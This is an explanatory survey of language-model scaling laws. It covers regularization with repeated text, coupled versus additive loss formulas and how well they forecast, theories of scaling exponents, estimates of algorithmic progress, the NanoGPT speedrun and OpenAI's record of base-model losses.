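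Ensembles are much less attractive when fresh text is plentiful. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares them with single larger models at equal training compute and finds that most ensembles have higher loss, though the gap shrinks with scale. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds in simulations with limited text that it is better to widen a single model at low compute and to combine several very wide models at high compute.

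The usual weight decay setting may have stayed in use for so long because most language models were trained for only one pass over their text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay did not help in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, but that removing it made ordinary models much worse during 96 passes over 1 billion tokens.

Weak regularization also distorted comparisons with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Xu and colleagues trained 257-million-parameter models of both kinds on 100 million distinct tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so this small difference does not show that the ordinary model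 is better. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that diffusion models also overfit, in runs of up to 1,000 passes.

Hiding tokens during training can still help an ordinary model. Xu's group added a second training loss for predicting the next token when some earlier tokens are hidden. This lowered validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was already trained with strong weight decay.

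### Whether larger models still win

When the training text is fixed, larger models still reach lower losses, but only if regularization is strong enough for their size. Methods other than weight decay can also provide this regularization. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models of three sizes on 1 billion distinct tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size.

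| Parameters | Best loss, 512 sequences per batch | Best loss, 64 sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss was only 0.012 nats lower than the 474-million-parameter model's with large batches, but 0.116 nats lower with small ones. Min suggests that the noisier gradients of small batches probably make memorising harder. Three more changes lowered the largest model's loss further, to 2.946: joining the documents into new sequences for each pass, using one table for input and output embeddings, and applying weight decay to that table. The best number of passes for that model rose from 8 with large batches to 20 with small ones and 32 with all the changes.

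Small batches require many more steps, which must run one after another. Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens and estimated that getting close to the lowest loss would take over 20 years. The experiments were far too small for this to be a reliable forecast, but a real project might have to accept a higher loss to finish in time.

The benefit of more text also depends on model size. Hoffmann's additive formula implies that a given increase in text lowers the loss by the same amount for models of every size. Xu and colleagues found that the same increase helped larger models more, even after they tuned the regularization. Their formula combines size and data inside one bracket, much as Kaplan's did in 2020, but adds an irreducible loss. Its typical error was 0.008 nats, compared with 0.027 for the additive formula. In the table of Kaplan's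 predictions, going from 100 million to 1 billion tokens likewise helps the larger model more, lowering the loss by 0.69 nats for 1 billion parameters and by 0.30 for 10 million.

Even with good regularization, increasing model size alone eventually stops helping. By Kim's formula, a 1.4-billion-parameter model is within 0.04 nats of the limit for 200 million tokens. Baron's group saw the loss of single models eventually rise with more compute even after adjusting the settings, possibly because they had extrapolated them too far.

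The experiments that combined repeated text with stronger regularization used at most 6 billion distinct tokens, about 1/2,500 of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. Kim and colleagues found that the proportional savings in text were similar from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but that range is too narrow to show how much repeated text would help larger models at the scale of Llama 3.

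## How well the formulas predict, and why loss might follow them

A scaling law can fit small runs closely and still predict a large one badly. A better test of the law is how well it predicts runs that were not used to fit it.

### Fitting a law and forecasting a large run

To fit the formula, a program starts with a list of finished runs, each with its parameter count, training tokens and final loss. It guesses the constants, compares the predicted losses with the measured ones, and adjusts the constants to reduce the total error. Many studies compare the logarithms of the losses. They also use the Huber penalty, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a single bad run has little influence on the curve.

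The search for the best-fitting constants can go wrong even when there are only five. Some constants are in the thousands and others are below 1, and quite different combinations fit almost equally well, so a program can stop too early, as Hoffmann's did. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, restarted each search 2,000 times to guard against this.

The best-known forecast for a large model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and measured their final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted

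L(C) = a × C^b + c

where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss fell on the curve. The company published a chart of the result but not the constants, the compute or the size of the error.

Researchers have published the size of the errors in more recent forecasts. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models at the Chinese company StepFun and predicted the results of six runs outside the range of their fit. The largest had 25.1 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest model on their regular grid, and the prediction for it was off by 0.47 per cent. In 2026 the forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 0.2 per cent of the actual result.

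A law in compute alone, like OpenAI's, applies only when model size and data grow together in one fixed way. Predicting the loss of a smaller model trained for longer requires a formula in both N and D, usually Hoffmann's additive one.

### Where the additive formula goes wrong

Hoffmann's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, is accurate in the middle of a grid of runs and less accurate at the edges. Videau and colleagues found that its errors form a saddle, with one sign where model size and data are badly out of balance and the opposite sign where both are small or both are large.

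The saddle arises because an additive formula, f(N) + g(D), gives small and large models the same benefit from extra data. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how that benefit changes with model size, is therefore zero everywhere, whatever f and g are. A non-zero mixed derivative thus rules out every additive formula.

Li and colleagues tested whether the loss is a sum of separate terms for model size N and training tokens D. For each model size, they subtracted the loss after √2·D tokens from the loss after D tokens, which cancels any term that depends only on N. If the loss were such a sum, the difference would be the same for every model size, but it varied.

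Videau's group estimated the mixed derivative on the 404 configurations of Li's grid by fitting a small curved surface through the neighbours of each run. The estimates were non-zero across the grid and mostly negative, meaning that larger models gain more from extra data. The consistent sign is more convincing than the non-zero values, which noise alone could produce.

To allow for the interaction, the group added one exponent, k:

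L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. When k is below 1, the curve is flatter where the sum in the brackets is large, so more text helps a model less if its small size already keeps that sum high. Kaplan's formula for limited datasets had a similar outer exponent, but its value was tied to the other exponents.

Videau's group fitted both formulas to a second grid of 134 configurations that they trained at Meta, where the fitted k was 0.31. The table shows the two sets of average constants applied to four cases.

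| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, additive formula | Loss, coupled formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 10 billion | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| 200 million | 100 billion | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 2.66 | 2.73 |
| 2 billion | 100 billion | 2.37 | 2.32 |

In the additive formula, ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.29 nats for both models. In the coupled formula, it lowers the loss by 0.23 nats for the smaller model and 0.41 nats for the larger. The additive formula therefore predicts too low a loss for the two unbalanced runs and too high a loss for the largest run.

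### How much the extra exponent helps

For each grid, Videau and colleagues held out the largest models, the longest runs, a few runs beyond the grid in both directions, and random runs from the interior. The table gives the average error in per cent.

| Held-out runs | Li's grid, additive | Li's grid, coupled | Meta's grid, additive | Meta's grid, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the grid | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
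| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

At a loss of about 2 nats, an error of 5.17 per cent is 0.10 nats, or 11 per cent in perplexity, while an error of 0.70 per cent is 0.014 nats. The improvement on the largest runs of Meta's grid is therefore big enough to matter in planning, but it is based on only three runs. On the seven largest runs of Li's grid, the error falls from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent, a smaller change than the variation between repeated fits. The middle rows are better evidence because they cover 142 runs and the error falls by half or more in each case.

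The coupled formula can also be fitted with less compute. Videau's group fitted both formulas only to the edges of each grid, where small models train on many tokens and larger models on few. This took a tenth of the compute on Li's grid and about a fifth on Meta's. On the largest runs, the additive formula's error rose to 9.8 per cent for Li's grid and 14.6 per cent for Meta's, while the coupled formula's was 1.5 and 1.2 per cent. On Li's grid, the coupled formula did better with this smaller fit than with the full one, which suggests that seven runs are too few to rank methods closely.

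In a further test, similar to what OpenAI did for GPT-4, the group sorted Li's runs into 14 sets, each with a constant number of tokens per parameter, and held out the eight runs in each set that used the most compute. Separate laws in compute for each set had an average error of 0.99 per cent. The coupled formula, fitted once to all the remaining runs, had an average error of 0.60 per cent, and the additive formula 2.34 per cent. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the separate laws were slightly more accurate than the coupled formula. A laboratory that has already chosen a ratio in this range therefore loses little accuracy by using the simpler law.

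The strength of the interaction varies. k was between 0.77 and 0.90, much closer to the additive case, both for a set of runs trained on program code and for the data that Besiroglu's group recovered from the Chinchilla study. For the largest models in the Chinchilla data, the coupled formula was slightly worse, with an error of 1.28 per cent against 1.16. Some of this variation may come from badly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, which distort the loss differently in different parts of a grid.

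### Farseer, a formula with nine constants

Li and colleagues had proposed a more flexible formula, Farseer, a year earlier:

L = G(N) + B(N) / D^A(N)

In Farseer's formula, G, B and A are functions of model size, each with three fitted constants. For any one model size, the loss still falls towards a limit as a power of the number of tokens. In the Farseer fit, the exponent A drops from 0.46 at 100 million parameters to 0.31 at 1 billion and 0.19 at 10 billion, and B also shrinks. On the six test runs, Farseer's average error was 0.50 per cent and the additive formula's was 2.68 per cent.

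Videau's group could not reproduce this advantage. In their fits to Li's grid, Farseer's error on runs with more tokens was 4.13 per cent, compared with 1.98 per cent for the additive formula. Li's own fitting procedure did not give significantly better predictions in the same tests, except on runs with more tokens, where it matched the coupled formula. A likely reason is that Farseer's nine constants are hard to determine from noisy data, especially with some runs removed. Farseer did do well in the test with fixed ratios, with an error of 0.80 per cent, so the formula can fit well.

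The two groups also draw opposite conclusions from the same runs about the best number of tokens per parameter. It rises steadily with compute under Farseer but falls under the coupled formula. It also falls in two estimates taken directly from the slopes of the loss surface, without a scaling law. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the additive formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, and the coupled formula gives between 20 and 40.

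Li and colleagues point out that a rising ratio matches how developers train recent models, but this is weak support because developers train small models for longer mainly to save compute after training. The direct estimates are stronger evidence for this dataset. On Meta's grid, however, the coupled formula predicts that the best ratio rises, so neither trend holds in general.

### Why the irreducible loss is hard to pin down

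Adding k lowered the estimated floor, E, from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Li's. (The grids use different text, so their floors are not comparable.) Videau and colleagues do not conclude from the 0.03 estimate that the text in Li's grid is almost perfectly predictable. A curve can flatten because it is approaching a floor or because the part above the floor falls more and more slowly, which is the effect of a small k. None of their runs was large enough to show which was happening.

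With the constants from Meta's grid, the two formulas differ by at most 0.07 nats in the four cases above. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the additive formula predicts a loss of 1.85 nats and the coupled one 1.51. Only runs far larger than those in the grid could show which formula's floor is closer to the true floor, and even their losses would be above it.

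Farseer's formula has no fixed minimum loss. Its first term keeps falling towards zero as the model grows, although Li's group describes that term as the irreducible loss plus a size term. The lack of a minimum makes hardly any difference to the fit over the measured sizes, but it would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

The choice of floor also changes the exponents that a theory has to explain. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys published fits of loss against compute and finds that nearly all those without a floor have exponents near 0.05, far below the Chinchilla exponent for the loss above its floor.

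### Splitting the loss into parts

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, offer another reason why the curve might flatten: only one part of the loss falls with model size. They sort predictions by the rank that the model gave to the correct token. Let p be the share of tokens at each rank, and let Q be the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token at that rank. Dividing each Q by their sum, C, turns them into a distribution q. The loss is then exactly

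L = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p / q) − ln C

The first term, error-entropy, is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is the top rank. The second, self-alignment, measures how far the model's probabilities are from its actual pattern of errors. The last depends on how confident the model is overall.

Suppose a model ranks the correct token first in half of cases, second in a quarter and third in a quarter, and typically gives it a probability of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Its loss is 1.23 nats, with 1.04 from error-entropy, 0.09 from self-alignment and 0.11 from the confidence term.

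Yan and colleagues measured the three parts in 32 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families on Wikipedia, web pages and code. Only the error-entropy fell steadily as models grew. It made up nearly 90 per cent of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. They think this is why the total loss stops following a power law.

The evidence for this is modest. Across all the models, a power law explained 86 per cent of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia and 84 per cent of the variation in the total loss. The figures were 90 and 87 per cent on web pages, and 72 and 67 per cent on code. Within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the total loss followed the power law better than error-entropy did on web pages. The fits also had no floor, which would make the total loss flatten in the same way. Error-entropy should have a floor too, because even an ideal predictor cannot always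 rank the correct token first. The decomposition helps describe how models improve, but it doesn't replace the irreducible loss as an explanation of the slowdown.

### Resolving a data manifold

A formula can summarise results accurately without explaining them. A theory of scaling should derive the exponent from something that researchers can measure separately.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, but the inputs that occur in practice may lie close to a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions, d. Suppose the network divides this surface into small cells of side s and approximates the right answer in each cell by a straight-line function. The derivation takes three steps:

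- Covering the surface takes about s^(−d) cells, so with a fixed number of parameters per cell, s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
- A straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
- The loss above its floor is proportional to the square of that error, or s⁴.

Together these give L − E ∝ N^(−4/d). In many dimensions, making the cells smaller takes a great many more parameters, which would explain why the loss falls so slowly. The theory also explains why different architectures have similar exponents, provided they learn surfaces of the same dimension.

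Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks that imitated a random network with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the last hidden layer, and their estimates closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. They also found agreement in simple image classifiers.

Language models did not match the prediction that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension in the smallest GPT-2 model was above 90. The true gap may be wider, because the estimation method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions and usually gives values that are too low. Sharma and Kaplan note that 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, since a function with a simple structure is easier to learn. Kaplan's exponent satisfies that bound, which is only 0.044 for a dimension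 of 90. The gap is larger for an exponent from a formula with a loss floor, which is the kind of formula the theory describes. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of only 11 or 12.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to data and distinguished two kinds of scaling. In resolution-limited scaling, the resource being increased is the scarce one, and the loss falls with a small exponent that depends on the data, as in the argument about cells. In variance-limited scaling, the other resource is scarce, and the loss approaches a limit. The remaining gap shrinks as 1/D or 1/width because it comes from random variation. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two occur together, so at any moment the scarce resource has the small exponent and the plentiful one has an exponent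 of 1.

An additive formula cannot reproduce this, because its exponent for data is the same whichever resource is scarce. The coupled formula can, at least in part. With the constants from Meta's grid, its exponent for data is k × β = 0.20 when data is scarce and β = 0.63 when data is plentiful. The measured interaction therefore raises the exponent, as the theory predicts, but leaves it well short of the predicted value of 1.

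### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns separate skills or facts, called quanta, each either known or not. Continuing a numbered list might be one quantum. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. The theory ranks them by how often they are useful and assumes that the frequency of the k-th is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a constant.

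A model that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors wherever it needs a rarer one. Adding up the frequencies of the skills it lacks gives a remaining loss, L − E, proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so L − E ∝ N^(−a). If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), so L − E ∝ D^(−a/(1+a)).

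Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss, which combined hundreds of these sudden improvements, fell smoothly with roughly the predicted exponents.

For real text, the researchers used the Pythia models. Loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, when they left out the largest model, which did not fit the curve. The theory then requires skill frequencies to fall with rank as a power of −1.083. To look for skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with rank as a power of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

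That result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. The predicted value of a is 0.083 and the measured value is 0.24, with a wide margin of error that runs from 0.04 to 0.44.

The prediction that the exponent for data is smaller than the one for size is a sharper test, and it fails for language models. Kaplan's values were 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size, and the corrected Chinchilla values are 0.366 and 0.348. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) suggests a possible way to fix the prediction for single-pass training. The time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency only under plain gradient descent. If each skill instead takes about the same time to learn, the two exponents are equal, which is close to the Chinchilla result.

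Two further assumptions are doubtful. Loss on most individual tokens improves gradually across several model sizes, so either most predictions draw on many skills or learning is not made up of discrete steps. The theory also treats skills as independent, but *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that some skills build on others. Michaud's group raises both points itself. It adds that in its model, parameters and data limit the number of skills separately, so the theory does not explain why larger models need fewer tokens.

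Part of the idea, that abrupt learning occurs beneath a smooth loss curve, has held up better. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues later split the loss of language models by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average. This does not show that abrupt learning produces the power law.

### Packing more features than dimensions

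A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more concepts, so their representations have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that interference from this overlap accounts for much of the loss that larger models remove.

We can treat each feature (a token or a concept) as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. Up to m features can have directions at right angles to each other, so they don't interfere. With many more features, some directions must overlap, and even in the best arrangement the overlap between two directions is about 1/√m. The resulting error is proportional to the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it.

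This result depends much less on the data than those of the other theories. In a small artificial model, Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the model represented. When it represented only the most common features, the loss depended on the total frequency of the features it left out, as in the theory of skills, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When it represented all the features, with overlaps, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

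The group then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that produces the scores for each token, nearly all tokens had a representation, and the squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. After allowing for a floor, the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of −0.88. Parameter count in that family grows as width to the power 2.5, so the theory predicts that loss falls as parameter count to the power −0.40. The measured exponent is −0.35.

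These are close matches for a theory with no adjustable exponent, but width and depth grow together in such families, so the test cannot separate their effects. Kaplan's experiments on model shape suggest that width is not the whole explanation. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 should have 63 per cent less interference than one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, yet its loss was no lower. The deeper model's extra layers must reduce some other part of the loss by about as much. Liu and colleagues accept that such a part exists and assume that it shrinks at a similar rate, but they do not derive that rate. Their theory also does not cover the amount of data or the number of training steps.

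### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for data from two properties of the text, both measurable without training a model. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The link is probably that a larger sample of text makes weaker correlations detectable, so a model can learn to use more distant tokens, and the second property shows how much those tokens reduce uncertainty about the next one.

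Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no adjustable constants. They tested it on GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models that they trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on WikiText. The predicted exponents closely matched the measured ones. They say no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text, though the superposition result for model width is arguably an exception.

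Of the four theories, Cagnetta's has passed the most demanding test on language models, because it predicts a different exponent for each text before any training. Superposition comes next. It predicts a single exponent that nearly fits several model families. Measurements of manifold dimension and skill frequency are too imprecise to confirm the theories based on them for language. But Cagnetta's theory applies only when data is the limiting resource, and the two text collections used to test it are tiny by current standards. It does not explain why loss falls with model size, or why larger models gain more from the same extra text.

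## How better training methods and more compute have lowered the loss

A scaling law holds only for the training recipe used to fit it: the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, text, and split of compute between model size and data. A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. When a developer's new model has a lower loss than its previous one, the developer may have used more compute, improved the recipe, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the loss alone.

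### Compute multipliers

Researchers express the difference between two recipes as a compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain. If the old recipe needs compute C to reach a given loss and the new one needs C/f, the multiplier is f.

The loss curve for the GPT-3 models, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048) with C in petaflop-days, can serve as an example of an old training recipe. At 100 petaflop-days, it gives a loss of 2.06 nats. If a new recipe reached 1.90 nats with the same compute, the old recipe would need (2.57 / 1.90)^(1/0.048), or about 540 petaflop-days, to match it. The compute multiplier is therefore 540 / 100 = 5.4.

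The curve is so flat that an 8 per cent lower loss is equivalent to more than five times the compute. Small measurement errors therefore change this multiplier a great deal. If the new model's loss were 1.92 instead of 1.90, a difference within the random variation between Kaplan's runs, the multiplier would be 4.3.

The multiplier is the same at every scale only if both recipes have the same exponent. If the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−b) under the old recipe and as C^(−b′) under the new one, the multiplier scales as C^(1 − b/b′). A new recipe with a steeper curve may therefore save little compute in a small test but most of the compute in a large run.

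Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how increases in scale can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. According to its 2025 scaling curve, the older recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the newer recipe appears 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company ran the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ operations, the older recipe might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which would make the newer recipe 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain comes from the larger scale. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold gains each year rest on the first calculation.

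### Gains that grow with scale

Ho et al. (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the published results of hundreds of language models to estimate how fast training methods improve. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, and they estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Better methods and larger compute budgets usually arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate in these results. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

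Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the type of normalization, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed validation loss. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlap. Even with generous allowances for better text, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

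The group then trained each recipe at a range of sizes. A modern transformer and one with components from 2017 had nearly the same exponent, so the ratio of compute they needed to reach the same loss hardly changed with scale. The LSTM's curve was shallower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

Hestness and colleagues found that architecture barely affects the slope, but their language models were all LSTMs or similar models. Transformers may have a different slope because they make better use of a long context.

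Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's. They assumed the Chinchilla law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. The waste grows with scale because the two rules lead to increasingly different models. The table gives their estimates for 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The multipliers are multiplied together, so the last column compares their logarithms.

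| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

A total gain of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate from Ho et al. Better text, better tokenizers and many small unmeasured improvements could account for the difference. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring in a decade.

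These shares depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while a compute-optimal model for 1.3 × 10²² operations would have about 10 billion. The result is also sensitive to the LSTM exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have improved the LSTMs. There is better evidence that the gap widens with scale than that the multiplier is 352.

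If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. The group considers a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they stay about twice as efficient as those transformers.

### Better training text

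The MIT experiments left out changes in the training text. These are hard to judge by loss, because a model trained on text that resembles the validation set will have a lower loss there even if it is no better elsewhere. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on many combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times.

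The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can retain more of their training text and would need more of it than heavy filtering leaves. They also point out that much research on model design aims to keep large training runs stable, which does not improve scores in a small experiment.

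In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach attributes more of the gain to how developers use text. GPT-2's training probably made many passes over a small collection of text, while later replications made one pass over a larger collection. Gundlach guesses that higher-quality text, with the amount held fixed, was worth a factor of 2 to 4. The newer text may also have an advantage on the benchmark because its content is closer to the questions.

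### A contest to reach a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 nats on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in the shortest time. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The text and the target loss stay the same while the training methods improve.

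The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and later cut that to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a May 2026 record set by adding a small adjustable gate to the attention step. With the gate, the model reached the target in 30 fewer steps, which saved 0.6 seconds and brought the record to 81.2 seconds.

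METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of earlier work 3.0-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold. The inventions include Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across different directions. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

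Because the early records mostly caught up with published research, the contest progressed faster than the field. METR also cautions that the records leave out failed attempts and that a method that helps a model of this size may not help one a thousand times larger.

A program may run faster because it uses the processors better, not because it does fewer operations. Gundlach estimated the operations behind each record and found that better processor use accounts for only about a 1.1-fold gain since 2024. Nearly all the rest came from doing less computation. Averaged over the seven years since GPT-2, the improvement is about 1.6-fold a year, close to the MIT study's estimate for models trained with 10¹⁸ operations.

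The close match is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the MIT experiments imply a total gain of 2.85, while the contest's average rate implies 6.77. Gundlach suggests that contestants have tuned their programs to the contest's one task, and that the MIT study missed some innovations.

METR estimated in July 2026, based on interviews with two frequent contributors, that each further 1 per cent speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 of labour. METR also had AI agents try to improve on the March 2026 record. The best agents did so more cheaply than people would have up to a budget of about $3,000, beyond which human work was the better investment.

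Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and a few other settings, but not the model's design. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and the better one reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. In later results from Prime Intellect, the best AI result is 2,726 steps and the human record is 2,600, which is about a fifth below the baseline of 3,290 without any change to the model's design.

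### OpenAI's loss record

Large developers rarely publish anything like OpenAI's record of its base models' losses on its own code. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are Pachocki's, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.14 |

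The loss fell unevenly. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses against release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

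Losses varied a good deal around the earlier line. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 nats below GPT-3.5's, a larger drop than the line shows between 2022 and February 2026. OpenAI's base models then improved very little until 2026. From GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 nats a year, so the recent rate is nearly four times that average.

### Why the loss might fall faster

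Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown under steady growth. Let effective compute be the compute of a run times the multiplier of its recipe. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the loss above the floor E falls with exponent b, then

yearly fall in loss ≈ b × (L − E) × ln g

As the loss L approaches E, the same proportional growth in effective compute lowers L by less. Suppose effective compute had doubled every year before 2026. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from a lower starting point, with the same exponent, effective compute would have to grow more than 128-fold (2⁷) a year.

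No developer could sustain that for long, but one could manage a large jump after a delay. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI did this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its research continued and its supply of processors grew. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the next base model, which is enough time for another large training run.

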